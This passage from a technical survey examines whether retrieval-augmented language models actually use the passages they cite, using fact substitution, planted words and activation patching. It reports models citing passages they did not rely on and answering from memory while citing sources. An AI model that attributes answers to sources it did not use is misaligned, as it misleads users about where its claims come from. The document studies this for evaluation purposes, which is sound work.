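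Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from these scores. First, the predictor was trained on complete records, while the search runs it on records with most of the hours set to zero, although its steady accuracy suggests that it handles them well. Second, the predictor always receives the latest chest X-ray and heart tracing, because Nnamdi and colleagues treat them as background. The search can't select or remove them, so even if a prediction depended mainly on the X-ray, the selected evidence would consist only of measurements and report text.

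## Testing by changing what the passages say

If a model learned an answer well in training, deleting passages can't show whether it took the answer from them, because its confidence stays high either way. Counterfactual substitution instead replaces the fact in the passages with a false one, so that the passages conflict with what the model learned. If the passages now give one date and the model learned another, its new answer usually matches only one of them.

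### Swapping one fact for another

The method comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They started with questions that a reader had answered correctly from a single passage, and then followed four steps:

1. Keep the question if its answer is a person, date, number, organization or place.
2. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset.
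3. Run the reader on the edited passage.
4. Record whether it gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

In one example, the edited passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the reader still answered "Germany", which it could no longer have copied from that sentence.

Longpre and colleagues summarize the results with a memorization ratio:

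original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

In one experiment, 17% of the new answers were the original answer and 47% were the substitute, so the ratio was 17/(17 + 47), or 27%. The ratio leaves out the other 36%, which were neither.

The ratio increased with model size. For questions whose answers had also appeared in training, it was below 15% in a model with 60 million parameters and at least 50% in one with 11 billion. It also depended on the training passages, because a reader that often received irrelevant passages learned to answer without them. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with a reader trained on 100 passages per question, which contained the right answer almost 90% of the time, and found a ratio of only 3.6%.

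Editing a passage can make the answer harder to find. People looking for the answer picked the substitute 82% of the time in edited passages, compared with 91% for the right answer in unedited ones. When a neural reader misses the substitute, the edited passage may therefore have been confusing.

### The bridge with a false date

Suppose the reader answers "1931, from A", and an experimenter then changes 1931 to 1957, either in both passages that give the date or only in A.

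| New answer | 1957 in A and B | 1957 in A alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The model followed the passages, but either A or B could be responsible | A was enough to set the answer, even though B disagreed |
| 1931 | The model answered from memory, or 1931 was still visible somewhere | B or memory kept the answer at 1931, and A may still have contributed to the original answer |
| Another year, or no year | Undecided | Undecided |

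Changing both passages tests whether the model answers from the passages or from memory. Changing only A makes an answer of 1931 much harder to interpret, because the model could have taken it from B or from memory.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that 1931 is the more likely answer when only some passages change. Their reader received 100 passages, of which about 17 on average mentioned the answer. When they put a false answer in a random half of those, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the false one 25% of the time. They conclude that the reader uses its memory to choose between conflicting passages. Part of the preference for the original may instead arise because a random substitute can fit badly with the rest of its passage, as the reader favored the original less when the substitute was more realistic.

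The result also depends on which passages are edited. Editing a random quarter of the passages that mentioned the answer changed the reader's answer in 8% of cases, but editing the quarter that the retriever had ranked highest changed it in about 30%. When Chen and colleagues left only the passage with the most attention unedited, the reader still gave the original answer more often than the false one, by 41% to 33%. So if the reader relies on A most, changing A alone may be enough to change the answer. Otherwise, the answer may stay at 1931 even though A had some influence.

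An experimenter could also put 1957 in A and 1962 in B. The answer would then indicate which source the model uses when all three disagree, but not which one it used when they agreed.

Substitution shows that a value in the passages affected the answer, but not that the reader took account of what the passage stated about that value. Chen and colleagues also edited sentences to keep the answer but remove the support for it. In a passage about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, for example, they changed "won" to "did not win". The reader still gave the original answer 71% of the time when they negated every sentence containing it, and 87% of the time when they put the verb in the future tense instead. Some of these answers may have come from memory, but this reader seldom relied on memory in the substitution test, so it probably picked out a date near the relevant words.

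### Answers from memory in six models

Abbas and colleagues applied substitution to language models that cite their passages. They tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Each model received 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for answers of a few sentences, with five retrieved passages per question.

They replaced a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages but not in the question. Decided cases are those the test could assign to memory or to the passages. The rate is the share of decided cases assigned to memory, so it has the same form as Longpre and colleagues' ratio.

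| Model | From memory | Decided cases | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

In one case, the edited passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5 7B correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037, but still cited two of them. In another case, the model followed the edit and wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967. The year is obviously wrong, but the citation correctly identifies its source.

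For the four models larger than 1.5B, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. A citation therefore did not indicate that the model had used its passages.

The rate rises with size in the Qwen family, although the 3B and 7B models have nearly the same rate and most of the evidence for the trend comes from the smallest and largest models. Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so the family matters too. A low rate can also mean that a model has little to remember. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran a similar test on 31 models and found that some small ones almost never answered from memory when asked who wrote a book. Even without contradicting text, those models couldn't name any of the authors in the set. The smallest Qwen model's 1.2% rate may have a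 similar explanation, so it isn't necessarily a sign of careful reading.

### How the edit changes the rate

The rate also depends on how far the new date is from the true one. By default, Abbas and colleagues shifted dates by 18 to 40 years, a range that includes the 26-year change from 1931 to 1957. They also tried a smaller and a larger shift on two of the models.

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
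|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model has good reason not to rely on a passage that says a steel bridge opened in 1781. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they think the smallest change comes closest to testing where an answer came from.

The number of example answers in the prompt had a similar effect. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

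In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but also stated the true one and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The test hadn't allowed for such answers. Asked when the last season of the TV show *Jersey Shore* aired, the model answered 2029, as in the edited passages, and added that the dates looked unusually high and might be an error. The 7B model did this once and Llama five times. Some of the false dates were in the future, but about four fifths of the 140 cases involved an ordinary year that conflicted only with what the model had learned in training.

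Abbas and colleagues count these cases as answers from the passages because the model reported the edited value. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 56/280, or 20.0%. Counting them as answers from memory would raise it to 196/420, or 46.7%. The original count follows their definition, but a single label is incomplete because these answers clearly drew on both sources.

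People also found these cases hard to classify. Three graduate students judged 120 of the 14B model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority verdict matched the labels 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the students attributed the answer to memory and the label attributed it to the passages. In 15 of those 18, the answer followed the passage but included an objection to it.

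More recent models seem to follow a false statement almost every time if it stands alone. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when each model first gave its own answer and then read that a new source disagreed. Telling models to use their own knowledge lowered the rate to between 6% and 71% across five models.

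These figures don't show that newer models use their passages more than Abbas and colleagues' models did. A single blunt sentence contains no other clues, whereas an edited encyclopedia passage may still mention events that fit only the true date. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing a question could also change the rate at which a model relied on memory by 80 percentage points or more. A substitution rate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the type of edit, so researchers can compare two models only if they use the same prompt and type of edit for both.

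### The date left in the title

The first version of Abbas and colleagues' test had a mistake that greatly inflated their results. They replaced the value in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might therefore give the year as 2029 in its body. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but they counted this as an answer from memory.

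They found the mistake when people checked 97 of the labels and disagreed with 18, in 15 cases because a title still showed the true value. Depending on the model and dataset, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question for 31% to 95% of the answers that supposedly came from memory. They corrected the edits and repeated the test. ELI5 is a set of questions that need long explanations, and QAMPARI is a set of questions whose answers are lists.

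| Model | Questions | Rate in the first version | Rate in the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |

The uncorrected rates were about twice the corrected ones for the two Qwen models on ASQA. The uncorrected rates had also seemed similar across datasets, which the researchers at first took for a finding. The corrected rates for ELI5 and QAMPARI are rough because they are based on only four and three answers from memory, respectively.

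The same thing could happen with the bridge if passage B were titled "Bridges completed in 1931", or if it mentioned a 1981 ceremony for the bridge's fiftieth anniversary. Replacing "1931" everywhere would fix the title, but a capable model could still work out the true date from the anniversary.

The test also discards between 19% and 24% of the new answers, which have no label because they contained neither the true value nor the false one. These answers could considerably change the estimate of how often answers come from memory. Suppose 20 of 100 answers have no label and 8% of the other 80 came from memory. The overall rate would be about 6% if none of the unlabeled answers came from memory, and about 26% if all of them did.

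Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute. Nearly half were invented and appeared nowhere in the passage, such as "the oiled bird" as the meaning of *El Pollo Loco* ("The Crazy Chicken"). A few were the original answer in other words, and would have counted as answers from memory on a stricter reading.

Finally, the method can only test answers that contain a value to replace. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained one, compared with only 16.5% for ELI5 and 21.8% for QAMPARI. An explanation of why a bridge collapsed, for example, may contain no such value, and the test results would then exclude it.

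### Looking for remembered answers without an edit

Substitution is slow because the model must answer every question twice, and it works only if someone can edit the passages. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether an easier measurement could identify the answers that came from memory. They used the substitution results as the correct labels and scored ten methods by AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

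| What the method measures | AUROC, averaged over six models |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed value | 0.79 |
| The same, over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The effect of removing passages or keeping only one | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |

**Support.** The last row uses an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues think this test fails because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their argument is sound for ordinary passages.

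But the experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because the entailment model was given the edited passages. Qwen2.5 7B gave 35 answers from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them still contained the value in the answer. A good checker should have detected that the passage gave 1957 and the answer 1931. Instead, the entailment model gave these answers a higher average support score (0.33) than the answers from the passages (0.21). Three other entailment models did little better. So the result mainly shows that these checkers miss a changed number. A better checker would do well on edited passages, but with unedited ones it still couldn't tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passage.

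Leave-one-out testing, which removes one passage at a time, had an average AUROC of about 0.61. ContextCite, which estimates each source's influence from many random deletions, scored 0.51 on the one model Abbas and colleagues tested it with. Deleting a passage removes support for its date but adds none for any other date, so a model with a second source can still give the same answer.

The most successful methods run the model over an answer it has already written, with and without the passages, and compare its predictions at the point where the value appears. Suppose the model gives "1931" a probability of 95% with the passages. If the probability without them is 90%, the passages added little and the answer probably came from the model's memory. If it is 5%, the model's confidence in the answer came mostly from the passages.

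Looking only at the date makes the change easier to detect. A rise in probability from 5% to 95% is a change of 2.9 on a logarithmic scale, but averaged over a twelve-token sentence in which nothing else changes, it shrinks to about 0.25. In practice, the detector isn't told which part of an answer to check. When Abbas and colleagues had it check every number in the answer and use the most suspicious one, AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

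### What the model knew and what it used

Abbas and colleagues divided 425 answers from Qwen2.5 7B by whether the model gave the same value when it had no passages. The contrast measures whether the model could have produced the date without the passages, but not whether it used them when it had them.

| | From memory | From the passages | Share from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knew the value | 29 | 191 | 13.2% |
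| The model didn't know it | 6 | 199 | 2.9% |

The model is more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it knows the value, which is why the contrast works at all. But a detector that flagged every answer the model knew would catch 29 of the 35 answers from memory and wrongly flag 191 others. Among the answers the model knew, AUROC was only 0.65.

Substitution has the same problem, though less obviously. The test makes the passages conflict with the model's memory and records which one the answer follows. Before the edit, the two agreed, and either could have produced the answer. The substituted date, 1957, may lead a model to copy a date that it would otherwise have recalled, or to fall back on memory when it had originally used the passage. The labels therefore describe how the model handles a contradiction. They are good evidence about the original answer only if the model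 uses its sources in the same way when they agree.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They compared a model's internal states with and without a passage to find out whether the passage had been in its training data. Across nine models, their main classifier had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95. But a model trained on a passage can still take the date from the copy in its prompt, and they state that their method can't identify the source of an individual answer.

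Even a detector that ranks answers fairly well may not be worth using. Suppose a system warns people about every answer that it suspects of coming from memory. A correct warning prevents a false impression, and a wrong one casts doubt on a sound citation. If both matter equally, ten warnings of which four are correct do more harm than good. In general, if missing an answer from memory is *c* times as bad as a wrong warning, warnings help only when

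share of warnings that are correct > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, more than half the warnings must be correct for warnings to help. None of the six models reached that level, however few answers the detector flagged. The best was the 14B model, at 45%. This is largely because answers from memory are uncommon, so even a decent ranking has many false alarms near the top. If a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 17%, and warnings could reduce the weighted total of missed cases and false alarms by 46% for the 14B model. But the system would have to attach a warning to 35% of its answers, and people might soon stop reading the warnings.

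### Edits that should change nothing

The reverse test changes the wording but keeps the meaning. If "The bridge opened in 1931" becomes "The bridge was opened in 1931", there is no obvious reason for the answer or the selected evidence to change.

Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". They accepted either name as correct, but at least 15% of the answers given after the change matched neither. When they read a sample of these, 40% were the original answer in a slightly different form, so strict scoring exaggerated the problem.

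Zheng and colleagues ran a reverse test of the selected evidence by replacing words with synonyms. For each noun, verb or adjective in a film-review sentence, BERT generated 30 natural-sounding replacements. The researchers kept those listed as synonyms in a dictionary database and used the one BERT rated most likely. For example, "story" became "narrative", and "great leaps of faith" became "big leaps of faith". Graduate students checked 100 of these edits and found that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that in all 91 the original selection would still have been adequate evidence.

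The table covers only the edits after which the predicted sentiment stayed the same.

| | Bastings and colleagues | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on five levels of sentiment | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Selection changed | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| One word entered or left the selection | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Two or more words did | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of changes at the edited word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

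In Lei and colleagues' system, most changes were small and local. For instance, the selector kept "story" but dropped "narrative". Bastings and colleagues' system is more puzzling, because most of its changes involved words that nobody had edited. Part of the difference may come from how Zheng and colleagues counted changes, since a soft gate that moved from 0 to 0.01 would count as one even though it barely affected the predictor. The nine edits in 100 that altered the sentiment could also explain some of the changes in both systems, but not most of them.

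The graduate students did little better than guessing at matching selections to sentences, after first studying ten pairs of original and reworded sentences with the system's real selections. Some gave reasons based on grammar or unusual words, which didn't help. Ten pairs is a small number from which to learn how a selector behaves, so the study shows that the pattern is not obvious, but not that it can't be learned.

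With current language models, an experimenter first has to know how much the output changes when nothing has been edited. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) recorded web searches by GPT-5.4 and then had it write its answers again from the same saved results. Between two runs on identical input, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. A reverse test that found changes in 15% of cases would therefore not be evidence that the edits had any effect.

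Their main experiment presented the facts on one page either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), but the layout had no clear effect on whether the model cited the page at all. A second, unedited page that supported the same fact lost almost no citations. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not be the only cause. But the facts were the same, so the number of citations a page receives partly reflects how it presents them.

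### Whether unstable evidence is unfaithful

A selection may still be faithful if a harmless rewording changes it while the answer stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many papers treat such a change as evidence of unfaithfulness. This reasoning assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, which Jacovi and Goldberg stated as a premise but did not argue is true.

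A change in selection without a change in answer doesn't necessarily mean that the selections misreport what the predictor read. A model may reach the same answer by different routes, especially when the evidence is redundant. Suppose that rewording a sentence in passage A makes a selector switch from A to B, and the predictor answers 1931 both times. In a select-then-predict system, the predictor received A in the first run and B in the second, so each selection is accurate and the instability is in the system itself. Zheng and colleagues used results of this type to argue that people don't understand how the selector chooses. The results support that conclusion better than the claim that the selections misreport what the predictor received.

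Stability does not prove faithfulness either. A system that always cites the first passage would pass every reverse test that keeps the passages in the same order, whatever its answers depended on.

Instability is more suspicious when a model produces its evidence alongside the answer or afterwards, because the citation can then change while the process behind the answer stays the same. Substitution can help distinguish this from a real change in what the model relies on. If the citation moves from A to B after a rewording, an experimenter can change the date in A alone and then in B alone, for both the original and the reworded text. If the answer changes with A in the original and with B in the reworded version, the citation has tracked a real change. If the answer changes with A both times and never with B, the citation to B is wrong. If neither edit changes the answer, the model may be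 relying on memory or on whichever passage still gives 1931. Changing both passages at once would separate those two explanations.

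## Citations to passages the model did not use

Most retrieval-augmented language models write their citations themselves. The system numbers the retrieved passages, puts them in the prompt with the question, and usually adds an instruction to cite. The model then generates citation markers token by token, like the rest of the answer. After "The bridge opened in 1931", it might write "[1]" because those were likely next tokens.

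*Citation Failure* (2025) scores each citation by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 1, the score would be (0.9 × 0.6 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.81. This score measures how readily the model writes that marker at that point, not the probability that passage 1 supplied the date.

Citing is therefore a kind of evidence selection, but it doesn't restrict what the model reads. Unlike the predictor in a select-then-predict system, a language model that cites passage A has read all four passages and can draw on any of them, or on memory, for every word. As in Lakhotia and colleagues' system, the marker comes after the claim and so can't influence it, though it may influence later sentences.

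### Different ways to add a citation

Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the documentation for its Command models, describes two modes. In the default "accurate" mode, the model writes the whole response and then adds citations to segments of it. In the "fast" mode, it cites as it writes, and according to the documentation the citations appear "at the exact moment the model uses a particular piece of external context". The timing of a citation doesn't establish that the model used the cited passage. If a marker appears beside "1931", the date could still have come from another passage.

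*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations afterward. It finds a trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often the citations are correct. The study measured whether the cited passages support the answer, so its results don't show which approach better reflects what the model used.

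A system can also control the form of a citation. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that requires a word-for-word quotation after each claim. While the model writes a quotation, the program blocks any token that departs from the source document. This guarantees that the quotation exists, but it limits only what the model can write, and the model has still read everything else. With this family of methods, 81.8% of the citations for a set of biomedical questions went to the first two of five documents, compared with the 40% expected if citations were spread evenly. The position of a passage may therefore affect whether a model cites it, unless the most useful documents tended to come first.

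Commercial systems often cite sources without being told to. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected more than 800,000 citations from ten search-augmented models that were prompted only to give an accurate and comprehensive answer.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

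1. The cited document is one of those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally influenced the claim.

They distinguish the claim from the statement, which is the text the citation is attached to. The statement may be the single word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A document can contain the statement without supporting the claim.

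The full version of their Berlin example has two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin", there are three possibilities:

- The model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it. The citation is faithful.
- The model already knows the answer and cites document 1 because it agrees. The citation is correct but post-rationalized.
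- The model already knows the answer and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there. The citation is post-rationalized and wrong.

The first two produce exactly the same output. Checking whether the document supports the claim can only catch the third.

A faithful citation can also accompany a false answer, because a model may accurately repeat a document that is wrong.

Wallat and colleagues think a model that answers from memory should leave out the citation or name its own memory as the source. This goes against the usual practice of giving systems higher scores when more of their statements have citations.

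The definition doesn't provide a test, so they propose two conditions that any faithful citation should satisfy. The first concerns what happens when the information in the cited document changes. The second, which is the one they tested, is that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same.

### Planting the answer in another passage

The test plants a few words from the model's answer in a passage that has nothing to do with the claim:

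1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites some of them.
2. The experimenters copy a cited statement from the answer to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The experimenters check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

In one case, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. Wallat and colleagues then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

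Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They ran a compressed version on 1,444 questions that people had typed into a search engine, with passages from Wikipedia. The model first lists the relevant documents and those it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with them. The final citations often differed from the plan. In 522 answers, the model cited only some of the documents on its list. This made Wallat and colleagues doubt the citations, but it is weak evidence because the model may have dropped documents it turned out not to need.

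They planted statements in three kinds of passage. The last two columns divide the same number of citations by different totals.

| Altered passage | Times planted | Same statement reappeared | Altered passage cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all plantings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
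| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

According to the paper's abstract, "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is the share of 476 answers repeated after the experimenters had planted matching words in a relevant passage, not the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that are unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, both original citations may have been faithful, and the test added a bad one.

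Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages lacked the claim. In the 679 cases where the model had cited an altered passage, they gave it only that passage. It produced the statement again in 115 cases (17%). Given only the passages it had originally cited, it did so in 261 (38%). They had expected the first figure to be near zero and the second to be higher. In some of the 115 cases, the model may have answered from memory, or the planted words may have hinted at the answer. Running the same questions with no passages would have helped separate these explanations.

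### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and added a control in which nothing is planted. Their prompt required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence, so the model had to choose between the altered passage and the original rather than list both.

Khan and Bhuyan copied four consecutive words from each cited sentence, choosing the four with the most letters. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model repeated its answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

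To score a new answer, they find the sentence that best matches the original claim and check whether that sentence cites the altered passage. They then subtract the rate at which this happens without any planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

They used three variants, as Wallat and colleagues had.

The main test uses a retrieved passage that the model didn't cite. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same output for the same prompt. The control rate is therefore zero by design.

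A passage from a different question replaces one the model hadn't cited. This changes both the passage and the planted words, so the control is a separate run with the new passage but no planted words. In 7,625 such runs across all the models tested, the model cited the new passage only 17 times (0.2%).

**A passage that the model cited for another sentence.** Here the result depends on how one counts citations, as explained below.

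The table gives attributable rates for the first two variants. HAGRID, Natural Questions and QAMPARI are sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and the answers in QAMPARI are lists. RAGTruth uses passages from the web.

| Dataset | Uncited passage | 95% confidence interval | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.4–17.8% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 6.2–12.0% | 4.4% |
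| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 11.8–18.2% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 1.8–3.9% | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven. This fits two of the datasets, but the three together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether RAGTruth's lower rate comes from its web text or its longer answers.

In the third variant, suppose an answer cites passage A for the opening date and passage B for the designer. The experimenter copies words about the date into B and runs the model again. If any citation to B counts, B will probably be counted because it is still the source for the designer. Scored this way, between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited the altered passage. These figures do not show that post-rationalization is very common, because the rate without any planted words was 100%, since Khan and Bhuyan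 had chosen only passages that the model already cited. Subtracting this control rate gives effects between −10.4 and −21.1 percentage points.

When the control rate is 100%, a change in the answer can lower the citation rate but not raise it, so these negative effects don't show that planted words discourage citation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the effect became positive again, at 10.6 to 19.7 points. Only RAGTruth, at 10.6 points, had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

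Wallat and colleagues report 55% for the same kind of passage. By their description, they too counted only citations for the statement they had planted, so their figure does not reflect this mistake.

### Training for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan used the same test on three search agents: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Training rewarded them mainly for final answers that matched the correct ones, though R-Search also earned some reward for its search steps. None of the reward depended on whether a citation pointed to the passage the model had used.

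The table gives the attributable rate for uncited passages.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Only one of the twelve differences from the base model was statistically significant. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8), but this difference was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan used passages from other questions or counted citations anywhere in the answer. R-Search was also worse on the other three datasets, though not significantly.

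The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. That is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so the study could have missed a smaller but worthwhile improvement. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. An improvement of 7 points was impossible on RAGTruth, where the base rate was 2.9%.

The agents had also learned to search repeatedly in their own format, but here each received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, so their citation rates cover somewhat different questions. The comparison lacked a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reward. Still, the results make it unlikely that rewarding correct answers also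 greatly improves citations, at least when the passages are fixed. Rewarding better citations directly is a separate approach.

### What a moved citation shows

When a citation moves to the planted words, their match with the answer must have influenced the choice of citation, since nothing else changed. This is good evidence that a model can choose citations by surface matching. Khan and Bhuyan go further and conclude that a citation leads to matching wording and doesn't identify the answer's source. The test doesn't establish the claim about the source, because it never changes the evidence for the answer.

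In the bridge example, suppose the model answers "1931, from A", and an experimenter adds "opened in 1931" to the irrelevant passage D. The model answers 1931 again and cites D. It may have taken the date from A both times and then looked for a passage with matching words. It may equally have answered from memory both times. Substitution, which changes the date in A and B to 1957, can help to distinguish these cases. The two tests can come out in four combinations:

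| | Citation stays on A after planting | Citation moves to D after planting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the change to 1957 | The model uses its passages, and matching words don't mislead it | The model uses its passages but can choose citations by matching words |
| Answer stays at 1931 | The model relies on memory and cites A anyway | The model relies on memory and can choose citations by matching words |

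Planting flags both cases in the right-hand column, but post-rationalization belongs to the bottom row. A model that answers from memory and reliably identifies supporting passages would pass the planting test every time. The original citation to A in the top right cell may meet all three conditions for faithfulness if the date came from A, because the definition requires A to have influenced the claim but doesn't require that influence to be the reason the model cited A.

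The planted words may also give the altered passage some real support. Khan and Bhuyan instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and they acknowledge that citing a passage which now contains the claim's words could count as following that instruction. They didn't check by hand how often it did. In their example, the cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, so adding "Heath Ledger plays the" brought it much closer to stating the answer. Four words from the answer are more likely to make sense in a passage on the same subject, and for 186 of the 499 Natural Questions, all five passages came from the same article.

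The differences between the variants fit this explanation. Wallat and colleagues found that random passages with the planted words were cited 12% of the time and relevant ones 57%. Khan and Bhuyan also found a higher rate for relevant passages on every dataset. The rates should be about equal if models only matched strings, so the subject of the passage evidently matters too. Part of Wallat and colleagues' gap may have another cause, because Command R+ screens documents for relevance before citing, and the random passage always came last in the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan always put the planted words at the end of a passage, so the position of the words may also have had an effect.

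### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model to find out what makes it write a citation. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and simple questions with one supplied document. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In a second run, a sentence of the same form about something else replaced it. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it contained relevant information, and it already included the start of the answer, "The capital of Uganda is".

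After writing "Kampala", the model could open a bracket to start a citation or write a period to end the sentence. Van Dort and Heuss measured the difference between the model's scores for these two tokens. The relevant document shifted this difference toward the bracket, and the other document shifted it toward the period.

They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other:

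1. Run the model on both prompts and save the numbers that each part of the network produces.
2. Run one prompt again, but replace the numbers at one place with those saved from the other run.
3. Measure how far the preference for a citation moves.

The result is

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the bracket's score minus the period's. If the difference is 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and −2 after patching, the score is (−2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.25. That part of the network restored a quarter of the effect. This is a stronger test than observing that a part is active when the model cites, because the experimenter changes the part and measures the consequence.

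The path they found begins at the name "Uganda" in the document, where the first layer adds information to the network's representation of the name. Later layers pass this information to the same name in the question. The question's words are identical in both runs, yet patching the internal state at "Uganda" in the question could switch the citation on or off. The state at that word seems to record whether the document mentioned Uganda.

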